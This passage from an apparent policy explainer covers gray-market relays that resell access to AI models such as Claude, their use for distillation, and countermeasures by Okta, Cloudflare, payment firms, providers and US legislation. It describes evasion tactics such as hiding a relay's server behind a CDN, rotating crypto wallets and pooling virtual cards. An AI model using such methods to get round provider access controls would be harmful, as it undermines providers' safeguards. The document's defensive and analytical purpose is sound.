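Outsiders can report relays to the companies those relays depend on, as Okta did after studying two resale services. Before publishing its study, Okta notified Anthropic and Cloudflare, a large US content delivery and security company, about the infrastructure and patterns of abuse it had found. It also told Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud that the service advertising startup credit, and others like it, appeared to be abusing their credit programmes. Okta reports no reply from Amazon or Google, so it is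 unclear whether either closed any accounts or changed its offers.

Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main website advertising plans for the service that ran on new-customer credit. But as of 16 July 2026, it had declined to act on the service's domain for receiving requests from customers' software. The operator used Cloudflare to deliver that domain's traffic and to keep out bots.

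Okta doesn't give Cloudflare's reasons. A phishing warning may suit a website that exploits another company's brand, but it doesn't accurately describe an address that passes customers' requests to a model. The warning probably deterred some new customers. Existing customers could presumably continue because their coding tools used the second domain and never opened the warning page.

Cloudflare could also have given AI providers the address of the operator's server, so that they could look for accounts connecting from it. Okta traced the second domain's API to a server in Mumbai because the operator had at first left the API address outside Cloudflare's network. The operator then corrected this mistake, but a delivery network always knows the server's address. However, a network that gave up its customers' details whenever another company complained would also expose honest customers, so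 it would reasonably want evidence of fraud first.

### Payments at both ends

Payment firms have different opportunities to act on the money a relay takes from customers and the money it spends on accounts. WeChat and Alipay, the usual means of payment in China, belong to Chinese companies with no duty to enforce Anthropic's terms. About 40% of the services in Chainalysis's survey also took cryptocurrency. The service with the two domains accepted the stablecoins USDT and USD Coin, as well as bitcoin, ethereum and litecoin. The issuers of the two stablecoins can freeze coins in a particular wallet, which nobody can do with bitcoin. An operator can limit losses from a freeze by changing wallets and converting coins soon after they arrive. Okta doesn't mention notifying a payment firm or a stablecoin issuer.

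The operator has less choice when paying the provider, because it must use a method the provider accepts, usually an international card. Suppose one buyer uses 500 virtual cards for AI accounts. The provider may see 500 customers with different names, while the card issuer can see that one buyer funds all the cards. The issuer could interrupt hundreds of accounts at once by cancelling them. This wouldn't affect stolen API keys, and recruits who use their own cards would look like separate customers to the issuer too.

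### Sharing evidence between providers

A provider can get some of this outside evidence from its competitors. *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recently began sharing information to detect distillation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai identifies the Frontier Model Forum as a channel for cooperation on the problem. Little is public about what the companies exchange. The most useful items for finding pools would be relay addresses, repeated prompt templates, and signs that the same card, phone number or document has appeared at several companies.

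Companies can compare cards without exchanging the numbers openly. Each company runs its card numbers through the same scrambling function, which always turns a given number into the same code, and the companies compare the codes. But simple scrambling offers little protection. The first eight digits of a 16-digit card number can identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, which leaves seven unknown digits, or 10 million possibilities. A computer can scramble all of them in seconds and find the one that matches a given code. The companies therefore need to add a secret key to the function or use a method that reveals only the matches.

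Prompts are harder to share safely because a relay's logs include ordinary customers' code and private questions. But a template that a laboratory repeats thousands of times may contain nothing personal, so providers could share the template and the number of accounts that used it without sharing the conversations.

Competition law also limits how these companies can cooperate, because they are rivals. Sharing addresses linked to fraud carries less legal risk than sharing customer lists, spending or planned prices. Agreeing to refuse a customer is also riskier than having each company examine the evidence and decide for itself, because US antitrust law can treat a joint refusal as a boycott.

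Independent decisions also protect honest customers. If one provider wrongly bans a user and two others copy the ban, that user loses access to three companies' models because of one mistake. Providers should therefore respond to a shared signal by reviewing the account, not by banning it automatically.

### The White House memo and the bills in Congress

The White House's main statement on distillation is NSTM-4, a memo its Office of Science and Technology Policy sent to the heads of government departments on 23 April 2026. According to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026), the office promised to encourage US developers to share information more widely with each other, help them detect unauthorised extraction, and work with them on ways to hold those responsible to account. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from a US think tank,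 argues that the government still needs specific accountability mechanisms. As of October, the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026, deals directly with account pools. As introduced, the bill defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts to "entities of concern", letting them use closed US models (those whose owners keep the underlying files private) despite the location restrictions in the owner's terms. The definition excludes services that only help people in these countries reach the internet for free expression, which would protect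 many VPNs.

This definition doesn't require distillation. An "entity of concern" includes any foreign person located in China or Russia, so a relay whose only customers were students in Shanghai could qualify. The bill could therefore bring federal penalties for violating a restriction that is now mostly company policy. However, the government would assess only account suppliers that are themselves entities of concern, so an independent operator in India who served Chinese customers might not be assessed.

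The Secretary of State would have 180 days to identify distillers and account suppliers. A committee of officials would then consider adding those that later took part in distillation to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods and technology. The president could also freeze the assets of those identified. An asset freeze could matter more to a relay, because US clouds, hosts and delivery networks would generally have to stop dealing with a sanctioned operator. Cloudflare could then no longer decide for itself whether to serve that operator. These companies would still have to recognise the operator if it returned under another name.

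The bill would also create a public list of attackers that conducted or directed distillation, so an account supplier that did neither would not appear on it. Model owners could report distillation and account networks to the Commerce Department in confidence through a separate channel. The bill doesn't extend that channel to hosts or payment firms, or establish how warnings would reach other providers.

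何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports criticism that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at any time. Critics want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, because the government might otherwise depend on AI companies' claims. The objection about terms of service is only partly right for distillation, since the bill also requires extracting a model's capabilities to build or improve another model. It applies more strongly to account suppliers, whose status depends on the location rules in a company's terms.

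The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million through 2031 if Congress provides the money. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

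A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, has sponsors from both parties. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) reports that the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, 180 days to start work with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and voluntary standards for detecting them. A common definition would make shared evidence easier to compare, but voluntary standards would not require a host to remove a relay.

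Several other measures concern remote access to chips rather than to models. A company that rents chips in an overseas data centre can train its own model on them, while a relay's customer can only send requests to someone else's. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) describes a bill that would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled equipment, and a new rule that covers some overseas data centres serving Chinese companies. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, 4 December) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package.

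| Measure | Bearing on relays | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo NSTM-4 | Support for detection and information sharing | Issued on 23 April |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Possible sanctions on account suppliers | Approved by a House committee; not law by mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards against distillation | Referred to the House science committee in October |
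| Remote Access Security Act | None directly; covers remote use of chips | Passed by the House |
| Commerce rule on overseas data centres | None directly; covers computing power | In effect since 19 November |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | None directly; cover chips and chipmaking equipment | Agreed for the defence package; not yet law |

### Sanctions, courts and Chinese enforcement

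The US government could put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List without a new law. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By October, according to Zhou, the government had listed no Chinese developer of open models over distillation.

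The US blacklisted Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary on 23 November, but not as a penalty for Alibaba's alleged use of Claude accounts. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* connects the decision to an investigation into whether a cloud company had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Alibaba called the listing erroneous.

The House committee on China has recommended referring distillation cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, The Straits Times reports. But according to 何, the White House memo treats the main US laws on computer hacking and trade secrets as inadequate against large-scale distillation. One likely difficulty with a trade secret claim is that a court may not regard a model's answers as secret, since the provider sells the same kind of answers to any approved customer. The use of stolen cards and keys is easier to prosecute, and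 prosecutors could charge an account merchant with fraud without mentioning a relay. A provider could also sue for breach of contract, but it would first have to identify the operator and might then struggle to collect damages in China. Neither Okta nor Qian describes a prosecution or lawsuit against a relay operator.

In May, Qian saw little interest among Chinese officials in a crackdown. Since then, the state security ministry has warned about relays, and the internet regulator has reportedly investigated DeepSeek and Moonshot over data sent to Claude. Both actions suggest that Beijing is more concerned about data leaving the country than about Anthropic's terms. It might close relays for that reason, which would also serve Anthropic's interests.

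### Does blocking restrain laboratories or feed the trade?

Supporters of access rules see them as a necessary part of export controls. Limits on chip sales restrict Chinese laboratories' computing power, but a laboratory that trains on Claude's answers benefits from computing power that Anthropic paid for. In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported Anthropic's argument that Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly in this way and that the US should tighten export controls. The NSA, CISA and FBI also claim that distillation shortens development considerably. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of data obtained through distillation. Hansen adds that slowing Chinese laboratories would give US companies more time to develop their models safely.

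A laboratory that uses distillation still needs chips to train its own model on the answers. Chip controls can therefore limit what the laboratory gains from those answers, even if the accounts stay open. IAPS wants the government to directly address this connection between distillation and chips.

Qian thinks blocking as a whole, like identity checks, rewards whoever can get round it. The suppliers this creates also serve spammers, phishing gangs and loan fraudsters, so a rule meant to contain one danger can worsen others. She warns that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could plausibly use the same methods as a blocked programmer and hide among the same customers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* makes a similar argument about incentives and notes that models built through distillation may lack the safeguards of the originals.

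Okta's findings are rough evidence that blocking only partly explains the market. Okta found English-language services, which suggests that cheap access has buyers even where users can go directly to the provider. The Chinese-language trade is larger, which suggests that blocking adds to demand. How much it adds is unclear, because many Chinese developers would want a discount even without a block.

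Anthropic could not open the Chinese market on its own either, because it would need the Chinese government's approval. If both sides allowed ordinary customers to buy access, many might leave the relays, and the laboratories' remaining traffic there would be easier to see. But a laboratory could tell its engineers to open ordinary accounts, as ByteDance's engineers reportedly did with personal subscriptions. The provider would know more about most of its customers but would still have to work out which of them were collecting training data.
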